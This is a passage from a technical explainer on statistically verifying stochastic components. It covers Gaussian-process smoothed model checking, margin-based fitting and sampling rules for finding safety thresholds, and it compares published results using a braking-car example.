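The proof treats a run as a list of jumps and the times at which they happen. The parameters change how probable a given list is, but not whether it satisfies the property. For any fixed number of jumps, this probability varies smoothly with the parameters. The total over all numbers of jumps is smooth too, because the derivatives grow only polynomially with the number of jumps, while the probability of a very large number of jumps falls much faster.

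A second result is that functions drawn from a Gaussian process with the usual kernel can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Together, the two results mean that the method can recover the satisfaction function of such a model with enough data, but they don't establish how much is enough.

The theorem doesn't extend to a neural network in a driving simulator, but the argument behind it still applies to some axes. Suppose the simulator adds normally distributed noise to every pixel, and the tester uses the standard deviation of that noise as an axis, with everything else fixed. Changing the standard deviation changes how probable each noisy image is, but not how the network responds to that image. The satisfaction probability therefore varies smoothly with the standard deviation for values above zero, however erratic the network is.

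The argument fails for the angle of the sun, which changes the underlying image, so sudden jumps remain possible there. Simulators can also introduce jumps, for instance by switching on the headlights below a certain brightness.

Even an infinitely differentiable satisfaction function can fall from 0.999 to 0.5 within a tiny change of conditions, and a tester who tries only twenty widely spaced conditions could miss the drop. Bortolussi and colleagues warn about jumps and also about continuous functions whose steepness has no upper limit.

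### Accuracy on a known function

Bortolussi and colleagues first measured the method's accuracy on a case with a known answer. Events arrive at random at a constant rate r, and the property is that fewer than four occur in one unit of time. The satisfaction probability is e^(−r)(1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6), which falls from almost 1 at r = 0.5 to about 0.3 at r = 5.

They simulated the process at 46 evenly spaced rates over this range, with 1, 5 or 10 runs at each, and repeated each experiment with 20 independent data sets. The kernel had a fixed amplitude and length scale of 1. The last column below gives the number of ordinary runs per rate that would produce the same average error if the tester made a separate estimate at each rate.

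| Runs per rate | Mean squared error (lowest to highest) | True values outside the 95% interval | Equivalent ordinary runs per rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 (0.0014 to 0.034) | 11% | 11 |
| 5 | 0.0064 (0.0011 to 0.014) | 6.3% | 20 |
| 10 | 0.0037 (0.0009 to 0.0086) | 4.8% | 34 |

Sharing information between rates helps most when there is little data. With one run per rate, the method is as accurate as using 11 runs per rate without sharing. With ten runs per rate, it matches 34, so the advantage shrinks from elevenfold to about threefold. With more runs, each rate's estimate depends less on its neighbours.

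The intervals are least reliable when there are few runs, which is when the tester needs them most. With one run per rate, the 95% interval missed the true value about twice as often as it should have, but with ten runs per rate it missed about as often as expected.

These errors are small enough to show the shape of the curve but too large to locate a strict limit on it. With ten runs per rate, the typical error is about 0.06. If the required probability is 0.99, the true limit is a rate of about 0.82. At a rate of 1.5 the true probability is 0.93, so an error of 0.06 could make that rate look acceptable. Errors near the top of the curve may well be smaller than average, but the published figures don't separate them.

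### Accuracy on the epidemic model

In the two-axis version of the epidemic experiment, Bortolussi and colleagues made ten runs at each point of a 16 × 16 grid, or 2,560 runs. The reference surface used 5,000 runs at each point. Over ten repetitions, the fitted surface differed from the reference by 3.7% on average, and the reference value lay outside the 95% interval at 4.7% of the points. The procedure took 1.5 seconds on a laptop, while the reference took about 13 minutes.

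The average miss rate doesn't show the weak spot already mentioned, where the true surface is steep and the fitted one is too low. If the misses cluster where the probability changes fastest, the map is unreliable there even though a miss rate of 4.7% over the whole grid looks ideal. Underestimating the probability reduces the usable range, but smoothing over a steep drop can also make the map overestimate the probability just beyond it.

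The time comparison also unfairly favors the method, since the reference used 500 times as many runs and was therefore more precise. In the 2016 journal version, Bortolussi and colleagues made a fairer comparison on three models. At 256 conditions, smoothed model checking with 10 runs per condition had errors similar in size to those of separate estimates from 100 runs per condition. The errors in the table are root-mean-square errors.

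| Model | Error, smoothed | Error, separate | Time, smoothed | Time, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 0.024 | 0.027 | 36.7 s | 1.2 s |
| Viral infection | 0.020 | 0.035 | 190 s | 1,204 s |
| Gene expression | 0.032 | 0.043 | 142 s | 1,100 s |

On the epidemic model, smoothed model checking was about thirty times slower. Simulating the runs took 0.24 seconds, while fitting the amplitude and length scale took 34 seconds. The earlier experiment was fast partly because those settings were fixed in advance. The other two models are slow to simulate, so doing a tenth as many runs saved more time than the fitting took.

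In the epidemic example, the method saved 23,040 runs but added about 36.5 seconds of computing, which suggests that it saves time overall when a run takes longer than roughly 1.6 milliseconds. If a run in a driving simulator takes a minute, avoiding the same number of runs would save 16 days on one machine.

The journal version also shows how to divide a budget of runs between testing more conditions and repeating runs at each one. With 1,280 runs of the epidemic model, the error was 0.040 for both 20 runs at each of 64 conditions and 5 runs at each of 256. With 12,800 runs, the error was 0.020 for 64 conditions and 0.013 for 256. More repeats give no information about what happens between the tested conditions, so a larger budget should go partly into testing new conditions.

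### A guarantee that doesn't need smoothness

The reliability of a Gaussian process's intervals depends on its kernel. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* uses a polynomial instead. It draws conditions at random, estimates the satisfaction probability at each, and fits the polynomial by linear programming, which also gives an error margin λ. With a chosen confidence, the polynomial is within λ of the true function on all but a fraction ε of the domain.

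This guarantee holds even if the function is not smooth, because a poor polynomial fit only makes λ larger. But λ is a single margin for the whole map, and near a threshold of 0.99 it would have to be well below 0.01 to be useful. That is hard to achieve with a simple polynomial when the true map is flat in one region and steep in another.

The method also needs many operating conditions. A standard bound for this kind of sampling gives about 2,000 for a quadratic in two variables with ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence. Each condition needs its own estimate of the satisfaction probability, and errors in those estimates have to be added to the margin.

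The excluded fraction is a more serious problem for safety work. Its size depends on how the tester draws the conditions, and the method doesn't show which conditions it contains. If the tester of the braking car drew conditions in proportion to use, the combination of 25 m/s and noise 3 would make up half a percent of the draws. A guarantee for 99% of the domain could leave out that combination, although the car nearly always fails there.

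### Reducing the cost of fitting

An exact Gaussian process calculation has to invert a matrix with one row and one column for each tested condition. The computation grows with the cube of the number of conditions, so doubling them requires eight times as much. Repeated runs at one condition don't enlarge the matrix because the model combines them into a single count. For a few hundred conditions, the inversion takes hardly any time compared with running a slow simulator. For 10,000 conditions, the matrix has 100 million entries, and the software has to repeat the calculation many times while it searches for the best length scale.

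Sparse methods summarise the function by its values at a smaller set of conditions, called inducing points. They assume that once these values are known, the individual test results add nothing to a prediction. With n tested conditions and q inducing points, computation grows roughly as n × q² instead of n³. The fitted map can't show features much narrower than the gaps between inducing points, so a tester who cares about the boundary needs many inducing points near it.

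Piho and Hillston combine inducing points with variational inference. They tried the method on an epidemic model that starts with 95 susceptible and 5 infected people, using 400 tested conditions and 100 inducing points. Fitting took 4.6 seconds instead of 24.6, and the average error rose from 0.042 to 0.049.

Their version can also update the summary at the inducing points as each new batch of results arrives, without going back to the old results. Extra terms in the variational bound represent the earlier data. This is useful when the tester alternates between fitting the map and choosing new tests, since fitting from scratch after every batch would multiply the computation. Stochastic variational inference fits the summary to small random batches of the data, so the computation per update does not depend on the total number of conditions.

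### Choosing tests to improve the whole map

Piho and Hillston start with a coarse grid and then use the fitted map to decide where to test next, because an even grid alone places many tests where the map is flat and easy to predict. Their algorithm draws a random pool of candidate conditions and groups neighbouring ones into clusters. It then scores the centre of each cluster and tests the highest-scoring ones. Without the clustering, the top candidates would tend to lie close together and give much the same information.

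Two scores were tried. One is the variance of the predicted satisfaction probability, which favours conditions where the map is uncertain. The other is the gradient of the mean latent value, which favours conditions where the fitted function changes quickly.

In the experiment, the adaptive versions started from a 10 × 10 grid and added 300 chosen conditions, while the others used all 400 points of a 20 × 20 grid. The reference came from 2,000 runs at each of those 400 points and took 59.5 seconds. The errors below exclude points where the reference probability was 0.02 or less.

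| Method | Average error | Largest error | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gaussian process, grid | 0.042 | 0.130 | 26.2 s |
| Sparse, grid | 0.049 | 0.151 | 6.2 s |
| Sparse, random additions | 0.049 | 0.210 | 7.3 s |
| Sparse, highest variance | 0.044 | 0.160 | 8.6 s |
| Sparse, steepest gradient | 0.044 | 0.136 | 8.5 s |

Choosing the tests recovered most of the accuracy lost to the sparse approximation, with about a third of the computation the full method needs. The gradient score gave a slightly smaller maximum error than the variance score. These gains are modest and come from a single surface with fixed kernel settings, so they don't establish which score is better in general. Piho and Hillston note that their kernel suits very smooth functions and that satisfaction maps may not be so smooth.

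Both scores are meant to improve the whole map, which is right when nobody has set a threshold yet. If the contract already requires 0.99, the variance score puts many tests away from the boundary where the probability falls to 0.99. For the same small uncertainty on the latent scale, the standard deviation of the predicted probability is about 15 times as large at 0.5 as at 0.99. At noise 3, the variance score would therefore draw tests towards about 21.7 m/s, where the braking car has an even chance of stopping in time, although the car drops below the contract's threshold at 18.7 m/s.

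## Fitting the map from safety margins

Smoothed model checking treats a car that stops with one metre to spare the same as one that stops with thirty. Quindlen and colleagues developed a method that uses the size of the safety margin. The tester runs the component once at each chosen condition and records the margin, and the software fits a Gaussian process to the margins. If the requirement is a formula in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on signals over time, the software can compute the margin automatically as the formula's robustness. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines robustness.

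### From margins to probabilities

The method treats each margin as the mean margin at that condition plus random noise. The mean varies smoothly with the conditions. The noise follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, ε, everywhere. Given a list y of margins from earlier runs, the Gaussian process predicts the mean margin at any condition x, with μ as the prediction and Σ as its variance:

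μ = kᵀ(K + ε²I)⁻¹y

Σ = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + ε²I)⁻¹k

Here K holds the kernel values between every pair of tested conditions, k holds those between x and each tested condition, and I is the identity matrix. These formulas are exact for normal noise, so the method needs none of the approximations that pass/fail results require. A run passes if its margin is above zero, which makes the predicted satisfaction probability

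p̂ = Φ(μ / √(Σ + ε²)).

The variance ε² under the root measures how much runs differ under identical conditions, and more testing does not reduce it. The other variance, Σ, measures the tester's uncertainty about the mean margin and shrinks as results arrive from nearby conditions.

In the braking example, the margin is the reported distance minus the distance the car needs. At 20 m/s and noise 3, the mean margin is 6.7 metres and ε is 5 metres. If many nearby runs have established the mean, Σ is close to zero and the formula gives Φ(6.7/5), or 0.91, which is the true value. If the tester has only a few distant runs and the prediction is still 6.7 metres but with a standard deviation of 10, then Σ is 100, the root is 11.2, and the predicted probability drops to 0.72.

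Uncertainty about the mean margin always pulls the prediction towards one half, which makes the map more cautious near a strict threshold. With Σ near zero, p̂ reaches 0.99 when the predicted mean margin is 11.6 metres. If the standard deviation of the mean is 5 metres, the predicted mean margin has to reach 16.4 metres. But p̂ is an average over possible mean margins, so it is not a lower limit on the satisfaction probability. Even at 16.4 metres, there is a 17% chance that the true satisfaction probability is below 0.99.

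The tester rarely knows ε in advance. The software can estimate it together with the length scales, or the tester can repeat runs at one condition and calculate the standard deviation of their margins.

### How much more a margin tells the tester

One run can give a usable estimate. Suppose the tester of the braking car knows that ε is 5 metres and starts with a standard deviation of 20 metres for the mean margin. A run with a margin of 9 metres raises the predicted satisfaction probability at that condition from 0.5 to 0.89. A tester who started by treating every probability as equally likely and recorded only the pass would get 0.67.

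The advantage of margins over pass/fail results is greatest at strict thresholds. *Transparent Meta-Analysis of Prospective Memory and Aging*, a psychology study, shows that reducing a normally distributed score to success or failure multiplies the measured effect by h/√(pq), where p and q are the proportions of successes and failures and h is the height of the normal curve at the cut. The square of this factor is the share of the information about the mean that a pass/fail result keeps.

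| Satisfaction probability | Information kept by a pass/fail result | Pass/fail results equal to one margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 34% | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 7% | 14 |
| 0.999 | 1% | 88 |

At 0.99 almost every run passes, so one more pass changes little, while its margin still shows how far the component was from failing.

These figures assume the tester knows ε. If the tester had to estimate ε from the runs at that one condition, a margin at 0.99 would be worth only about four pass/fail results. Assuming the same noise everywhere avoids most of this loss, because every run on the map then helps to estimate ε.

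Some requirements have no margin to record. *Active Sampling-Based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a person who judges whether each run was acceptable.

### When the noise is not normal

To predict a probability near 0.99, the method has to estimate the lowest 1% of margins, where it has almost no data, so it relies on the assumed shape of the normal curve. In the doctoral thesis *Data-Driven Methods for Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, Quindlen (2018) ran a simulated controller 500 times under one condition and found that a normal curve fitted the margins closely. This supports the normal curve in the middle of the distribution, but only about five of those runs would fall in the lowest 1%.

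There is also reason to expect trouble in that tail, because testers often define the margin by the worst moment of a run, and a single gust or missed frame can make that moment much worse than usual.

Suppose that on 2% of runs, whatever the conditions, the detector in the braking example registers the obstacle 30 metres late. At 15 m/s and noise 3, the car typically has 23.8 metres to spare, so it usually fails to stop in time after a late detection. The true satisfaction probability is about 0.982, below the threshold of 0.99. A model with normally distributed noise would fit the late detections by lowering the mean margin to 23.2 metres and raising ε to 6.5, and would then predict a satisfaction probability of 0.9998. The true failure rate is about 90 times the predicted one, and further runs would not correct the error. A pass/fail map would need many more runs but would eventually settle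 near 0.982.

In 450 runs there would be about nine late detections, enough to stand out if the tester plots the difference between each margin and its predicted value. The tester could easily miss a rarer fault.

Noise with milder tails causes larger errors as the threshold rises. Student's t-distribution looks like the normal distribution but produces extreme values more often. If the noise follows a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the true probability is 0.986 where the map predicts 0.99, and 0.994 where it predicts 0.999. In the second case, the true failure rate is about six times the predicted rate.

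### When the noise level varies

Noise whose spread varies with the conditions distorts the map even if it is normally distributed. Suppose the standard deviation of ε in the braking example grows steadily with speed, from 3 metres at 15 m/s to 7 metres at 25 m/s, but the model uses a constant 5 metres. At noise 1, the map puts the speed limit at 23.6 m/s. The true satisfaction probability there is 0.964, so the car fails 3.6 times as often as the contract allows. At noise 3, the map puts the limit at 18.7 m/s, where the true probability is 0.995, so the limit is slightly too strict.

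The speed limit moves less than the failure rate. At noise 1 the correct limit is 23.0 m/s, only 0.6 m/s lower than the one on the map. A tester who knows that the noise grows with speed could protect against this error by subtracting a small allowance from the limit.

Quindlen measured the effect on an aircraft autopilot in turbulence, where the noise level varied widely across conditions. Average prediction error was higher than in a version of the problem with constant noise, by 44% with the new sampling rule (described below) and by 93% with random tests.

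### Models for other kinds of noise

One remedy is to add a second Gaussian process that models the logarithm of the noise variance, so the variance stays positive. The software fits both processes together. The formula for the predicted probability is nearly the same as before, but a noise variance estimated for each condition replaces the constant ε².

In Quindlen's autopilot study, this model reduced the average error by 41% when the tests were run at the conditions with the most uncertain mean margin. But it was slow and numerically unstable, and it did not work at all with randomly chosen tests. Before relying on such a model, a tester could repeat runs at a few widely separated conditions to check whether the noise level changes.

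For non-normal noise, the thesis discusses models based on Student's t-distribution and on mixtures of normal distributions, but does not test them. A mixture could represent the late detections in the braking example as a separate small group. All the models the thesis surveys assume the noise has the same shape under every condition, so they would miss that a detector is late only in fog.

Lyu, Binois and Ludkovski (2018), in *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation*, compared three safeguards against a wrong noise model. Two use Student's t-distribution, either for the noise or for the whole process. The third fits only the sign of each result, so it loses the information in the size of the margin.

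*pacSTL* (2025) uses an estimate of the states the system can reach to calculate an interval that contains the margin with at least a stated probability. If the whole interval is above zero, the run passes with at least that probability.

### Choosing the next run

Quindlen and colleagues choose each new test by how much it should reduce the variance of the predicted satisfaction probability. This variance has no simple exact formula. They approximate it by multiplying Σ by the squared slope of the curve that converts a mean margin into a probability:

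V = Σ · exp(−μ²/ε²) / (2πε²).

On average, a run at the same condition leaves μ unchanged and reduces Σ to Σε²/(Σ + ε²). The expected reduction in V, which is the score for that condition, is therefore

V · Σ / (Σ + ε²).

The score is high where the mean margin is both close to zero and uncertain. Two older rules each use only one of these properties. Testing where the predicted mean is closest to zero can keep selecting conditions where the mean is already well estimated. Testing where Σ is largest uses runs on conditions where the component passes so easily that a better estimate of its margin would make no practical difference.

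The score counts only the improvement at the tested condition, although a run also improves predictions at nearby conditions. Counting the improvement over the whole map would require updating the Gaussian process for every candidate, and the first case study had 40,401 candidates.

Like the variance score in the previous section, this rule is designed to improve the whole map, and it strongly favours conditions with a pass probability of 0.5 over those with one near 0.99.

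The approximation makes this imbalance worse. V is smaller than a more accurate approximation, although the paper calls it an upper bound on that approximation. The mistake comes from the derivation in Quindlen's thesis, which sets the fourth central moment of a normal distribution to zero instead of three times the squared variance. Near a strict threshold, V is considerably smaller than the exact variance. If the mean margin is 11.6 metres and the standard deviation and ε are both 5, V is 0.0007 but the exact variance is about 0.0097.

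V can also be much too high. With a mean margin of zero, a standard deviation of 10 metres and an ε of 5, it comes to 0.64, although the variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25. Quindlen and colleagues use V only to rank conditions and advise against calculating error bounds from it. Even the ranking needs care near a threshold of 0.99.

### Keeping a batch spread out

If several simulations can run at once, choosing a batch of conditions before updating the map is faster. The conditions in a batch must not be bunched together. Piho and Hillston spread them out by clustering the candidates, while Quindlen and colleagues use a determinantal point process, a way of drawing random sets that makes similar members unlikely to appear together.

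The procedure first turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw 1,000 candidate conditions, so high-scoring conditions appear more often. This step takes little computation because it runs no simulations. The procedure then builds a matrix of similarities between the candidates and draws a batch from them. The probability of drawing a given batch is proportional to the determinant of the submatrix for that batch.

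For two conditions with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². With the kernel from the earlier speed example, the similarity is 0.85 between 20 and 22 m/s and 0.02 between 20 and 30 m/s. The determinants are 0.28 and almost 1, so the procedure is about 3.6 times as likely to choose the widely separated pair. Larger batches work the same way, and the determinant is zero if any two members are identical.

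### The three case studies

The first case study is the controller mentioned earlier, which must keep a system close to a reference path while learning two unknown properties of that system. Those two properties are the axes of the map. Each experiment began with 50 randomly chosen runs and added batches of 10 until it reached 450. Quindlen and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times, giving every sampling rule the same starting data.

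At the end, the new rule had an average error 29% lower than the rule based on the mean margin, 31% lower than the rule based on Σ, and 35% lower than random sampling.

V also tended to be high where the map was least reliable. Removing the 5% of predictions with the highest V lowered the average error by 12% to 22%, depending on the sampling rule, and removing 10% lowered it by 40%. In practice the tester does not know the true probabilities, but can use V as a guide to which parts of the map to distrust.

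The improvement shrinks as the noise grows. The thesis reports the 29% to 35% range for a low-noise version of the controller. At the standard noise level the improvement was 23% to 27%, and at a higher level the new rule was hardly better than random sampling. When the noise is large, each run changes the map only slightly wherever it takes place, so the choice of location matters less.

The second study used the drone mission described earlier, and required a minimum mission score at wind speeds up to 40 km/h. The rule chose one run at a time, and its average error over 250 repetitions was 10% to 20% lower than the alternatives'.

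The third study tested an aircraft autopilot that had to stay within 55 feet of its starting altitude for 50 seconds in turbulence. The map had four axes: the initial roll, pitch and heading, and the aircraft's resistance to pitching. The new rule had 27% less error than random sampling and the rule based on Σ, but only slightly outperformed the older rule based on the mean margin. The turbulence added little noise, so the satisfaction probability changed only where the mean margin was close to zero, and the older rule already placed its tests there.

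According to Quindlen's thesis, the improvement was only 7% to 9% under the autopilot's original 35-foot limit. The new rule still had the lowest average error, but a tester can't count on it to cut the error by a third on a new problem.

None of these comparisons tests the noise assumption. For the controller, Quindlen and colleagues calculated the reference probabilities by fitting normal distributions to repeated runs and averaging the noise variance over all conditions. The reported errors are averages over the whole map, so they do not show how accurately any rule located a threshold of 0.99.

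### The earlier version for systems without randomness

The method grew out of one for systems that behave the same way every time they run under the same conditions. Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Active Sampling for Closed-loop Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, fit a Gaussian process to the margins with ε set to zero. Each condition then either passes or fails, so the map divides into two regions. The formula becomes Φ(μ/√Σ), which gives the tester's confidence that the condition passes rather than the proportion of runs that would pass.

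Their sampling rule chooses the condition with the highest binary entropy,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is that confidence. The entropy is 1 when p is 0.5 and only 0.08 when p is 0.99. One run settles the question at the tested condition and reduces its entropy to zero.

Choosing the test condition with the highest entropy does not work when results vary from run to run. If a component passes half its runs at some condition, the entropy there stays at 1 even when the tester knows the probability precisely, so the tester would keep returning to that condition. Using the variance of the predicted probability instead avoids this, because that variance falls as the estimate improves.

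Without noise, the entropy rule misclassified 24% fewer conditions for the same controller after 350 runs than the rule based on Σ, and 35% fewer than the rule based on the mean margin. For the autopilot with its original 35-foot limit, the entropy rule misclassified fewer than 3% of conditions after 500 runs, a 37% improvement on the closest alternative.

These results depended on updating the length scales as new margins arrived. When Quindlen and colleagues kept the length scales at their initial values in the controller study, more runs sometimes made the predictions worse.

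## Choosing the next test near the boundary

Once a contract sets a threshold, a tester mainly needs to know which conditions fall on which side of it. At a speed where the car usually fails to stop, the difference between a satisfaction probability of 0.02 and 0.2 hardly matters. Researchers call this problem level-set estimation, which means finding where an unknown function lies above or below a threshold with as few evaluations as possible.

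Most methods assume that each test returns the function's value plus normally distributed noise, as tests that measure a safety margin do. Dividing the margins by the noise standard deviation ε puts them on the latent scale, where the satisfaction probability is Φ of the mean value. A probability threshold of 0.99 corresponds to a latent value of 2.326, written γ below. In the braking example, where ε is 5 metres, γ corresponds to a mean margin of 11.6 metres. Tests that return only pass or fail need different formulas, which the next section covers.

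### Why even coverage and worst-case searches fall short

Tests spread evenly over the map mostly fall far from the boundary. With speeds from 10 to 30 m/s and noise from 0 to 4, the braking car's satisfaction probability is between 0.9 and 0.999 on only about 11% of the map. Of 400 evenly spread tests, about 355 would fall outside that region.

A search for the worst case would instead lead to 30 m/s and noise 4, where the detector reports the obstacle at 40 metres on average and the car needs 90. Failure is certain there, so testing at that point does not help the tester discover that the limit at noise 3 is 18.7 m/s. The acceptable region may also be in several separate pieces, as Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005) point out in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, so searching around one good or bad point can miss the rest.

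With one axis and little noise, the tester could find a limit by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. With two axes the boundary is a curve, so the tester has to locate many points instead of one. *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) proves that the number of points needed to cover the boundary of a continuous function at spacing r grows at least as fast as 1/r^(d−1), where d is the number of axes. At that rate, halving the spacing doubles the number of points with two axes and multiplies it by eight with four.

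### The testing loop

Nearly all the methods use the same loop, which Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) set out in *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes*. In slightly more detail, it runs as follows:

1. Run the initial batch of tests and fit the Gaussian process.
2. Pick a set of candidate conditions and compute the prediction μ and its standard deviation σ at each.
3. Score every candidate with the sampling rule.
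4. Run the component at the candidate with the highest score.
5. Add the result, refit the Gaussian process and return to step 2, until the budget runs out or a stopping rule applies.
6. Accept the conditions where μ − bσ is above γ.

The number b sets the required confidence. With b = 1.96, the model gives each accepted condition at least a 97.5% probability of meeting the threshold. Zanette and colleagues show that this is the best choice if wrongly accepting a condition is 39 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one.

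The candidates can come from a fixed grid, but the search then misses anything between the grid points. Bryan and colleagues instead draw new random candidates at every step. The number of candidates mattered little in their main test problem, where the best rule needed 106 tests with 1,000 candidates per step and 123 with 31.

### Rules that score one condition at a time

The simplest rules use only μ and σ at the candidate itself. Let π be the probability that the condition is above the threshold, which is Φ((μ − γ)/σ). Bryan and colleagues compared several rules, including these:

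- The misclassification rule scores a condition by min(π, 1 − π), the probability that the map currently puts it on the wrong side.
- The entropy rule scores it by the binary entropy of π (the formula given in the previous section), which ranks the conditions in the same order.
- The variance rule scores it by σ² and ignores the threshold.
- The straddle rule scores it by 1.96σ − |μ − γ|.

The straddle score is positive when the 95% interval for the latent value contains the threshold and negative when the whole interval lies on one side. It rises as the prediction gets closer to the threshold and as the uncertainty grows.

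Suppose the tester of the braking car has three candidates.

| Candidate | μ | σ | 95% interval | Misclassification probability | Straddle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.01 to 2.79 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.76 to 2.76 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| C | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.02 to 4.98 | 0.0004 | −0.69 |

Only C can already be classified, because its whole interval lies above 2.326. The next test would be at A under the misclassification and entropy rules, and at B under the straddle rule.

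B is the better choice if each test is a single run. On this scale a run has a noise standard deviation of 1, so one more run at A would reduce σ only from 0.200 to 0.196. If the prediction for A stayed at 2.4, about 680 more runs at A would be needed to lift the whole interval above the threshold. One run at B would cut σ from 0.9 to 0.67, which is just enough to reject B if its prediction stayed at 1.0.

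This example also shows how the entropy rule gets stuck, because a condition very close to the boundary keeps a high score however often it is tested. The table below gives the number of tests each rule needed in Bryan and colleagues' experiments to classify 99% of check points correctly, or 95% in the experiments with four axes.

| Rule | Two axes, smooth function | Two axes, function with jumps | Four axes |
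|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 617 | 7,727 | 6,254 |
| Entropy | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 6,121 |
| Variance | 207 | 4,306 | 2,320 |
| Entropy × variance | 117 | 1,621 | 1,210 |
| Misclassification probability × σ | 113 | 740 | 1,362 |
| Straddle | 106 | 963 | 1,265 |

On the smooth function, the straddle rule needed about half as many tests as the variance rule and a sixth as many as random testing. The two rules that multiply a measure of doubt by a measure of uncertainty did about as well as the straddle rule, so the exact formula seems to matter less than combining both measures. With the jumps, the straddle rule needed about nine times as many tests as on the smooth function. The entropy rule does not always fail, since it did best in Quindlen and colleagues' noise-free studies, described in the previous section.

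Bryan and colleagues designed the rule to find every combination of seven physical parameters that fits measurements of the cosmic microwave background. Each simulation took about three minutes, and choosing the next one from 2,000 random candidates took 20 seconds. They fitted the Gaussian process to the size of the misfit rather than to the confidence level, which was zero for most combinations and so did not show how badly each one fit. Testers fit margins instead of probabilities for a similar reason.

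The multiplier 1.96 is a convention, but it can decide which condition the tester runs next. In the example, any multiplier below about 1.79 would make the straddle rule select A instead of B. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed multiplier with a random one, whose square is drawn at each step from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. This version would select B on about 20% of draws and A on the rest. It also has a theoretical guarantee that the original rule lacks.

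### The LSE algorithm and its guarantee

*Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos, Casati and colleagues, 2013) turned the straddle idea into an algorithm, LSE, that classifies conditions one by one during testing. LSE keeps an interval for each unclassified condition. After every test, it computes a new interval, μ ± bσ, and intersects it with all the earlier ones, so the interval it keeps never widens.

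LSE accepts a condition when the lower end of its interval is above γ − τ and rejects it when the upper end is at or below γ + τ, where τ is a tolerance. It then tests the undecided condition with the largest ambiguity, which is the distance from the threshold to the nearer end of the interval. If LSE did not cut the intervals down to their overlap, the ambiguity with b = 1.96 would equal the straddle score.

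As written, this tolerance allows LSE to accept conditions slightly below the threshold. A safety tester can prevent that by setting the algorithm's threshold in the middle of the tolerance band. A band from 0.99 to 0.995 runs from 2.326 to 2.576 on the latent scale, so the threshold would be 2.451 and τ would be 0.125. LSE then accepts a condition only if its interval lies wholly above 2.326. With b = 1.96, candidate A would need at most about 220 more runs instead of 680, because an interval narrower than the band must lie wholly above the band's lower end or wholly below its upper end.

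Gotovos and colleagues proved that LSE finishes and that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every condition ends up on the correct side to within τ. For N conditions, the proof uses a multiplier that grows with the number of tests t:

b_t² = 2 ln(Nπ²t² / (6δ)),

where π is the usual constant 3.14. LSE needs at most T tests, where T is the smallest number for which

T / (b_T² I_T) ≥ 2 / (τ² ln(1 + 1/ε²)).

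Here I_T is the most information that any T tests could give about the function. It depends on the kernel, and for the one introduced at the start it grows no faster than (log T)^(d+1). Halving the tolerance therefore takes roughly four times as many tests, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The proof makes three assumptions that matter to a tester:

- The function is a random draw from a Gaussian process with exactly the kernel and length scale that the software uses.
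- The noise is normal with a known standard deviation.
- The map consists of a finite list of conditions.

The first assumption is the hardest to defend, since software normally estimates the length scale from the same tests. A length scale that is too long makes the intervals too narrow, and LSE never changes a classification once it is made, so an early mistake stays in the map. Zanette and colleagues instead classify all conditions at the end, using every result, and report that this works better in practice.

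The guarantee's bound is also much too conservative for setting a test budget. With 400 conditions, δ = 0.05, the tolerance of 0.125 above and a prior standard deviation of 1, it is about 65,000 runs even in the easiest case, where every condition shares one unknown latent value. The multiplier is 4.4 at the first test and 6.1 at the hundredth, when candidate C would still be undecided. Gotovos and colleagues used 3 in their experiments because the theoretical values were too conservative. With a multiplier of 3, LSE accepts C, but the proof no longer applies.

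LSE and the straddle rule performed about equally well on measurements of network delay to 1,568 servers and on a map of chlorophyll in Lake Zurich. Both methods clearly beat the variance rule.

The same paper gives a way to choose tests in batches. A Gaussian process's variance depends on where the tests take place but not on their results, so the software can pick one condition, update σ everywhere as if that test had already happened, and pick the next. Batches of 30 chosen this way were only slightly less accurate than tests chosen one at a time, while taking the 30 highest scores was much worse. Batches can also save time between tests. On the lake, a boat would have had to travel more than six times as far to reach the same accuracy with single picks. On a test track, changing the obstacle or waiting for darkness also takes time.

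### Rules that weigh the effect on the whole map

A test at one speed also sharpens the predictions at nearby speeds, which the rules so far ignore. A look-ahead rule scores a candidate by how its possible results would change the map. With real-valued results, half of that calculation is easy. After a test at x\*, the variance at any other condition x becomes

σ₊²(x) = σ²(x) − c(x, x\*)² / (σ²(x\*) + ε²),

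where c(x, x\*) is the current covariance between the two latent values. Only the new mean depends on the result, and its distribution is normal.

Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) review the main rules of this kind in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*. The oldest, targeted mean squared error, selects the test that leaves the smallest weighted sum of variances, Σ w(x) σ₊²(x), where the weight w(x) is larger for conditions whose predictions are near the threshold.

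Stepwise uncertainty reduction instead adds up the misclassification probability, min(π, 1 − π), over the whole map. This total is the expected number of misclassified conditions, and the method selects the test that should reduce it most. Lyu and colleagues extended the method to noisy results and derived approximate formulas that make the score quicker to compute. Another version needs less computation because it counts only the effect at the tested condition, but it tends to choose tests at the edges of the map, a problem discussed in the next section.

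Truncated variance reduction (Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, 2016) adds up the variances of only the undecided conditions. A variance below a target counts as equal to the target, so reducing it further does not improve the score. The method allows for tests that differ in cost and for noise that varies across the map. For example, a tester could use it when fog tests cost ten times as much as clear-weather tests, or when the margins vary more at high speed.

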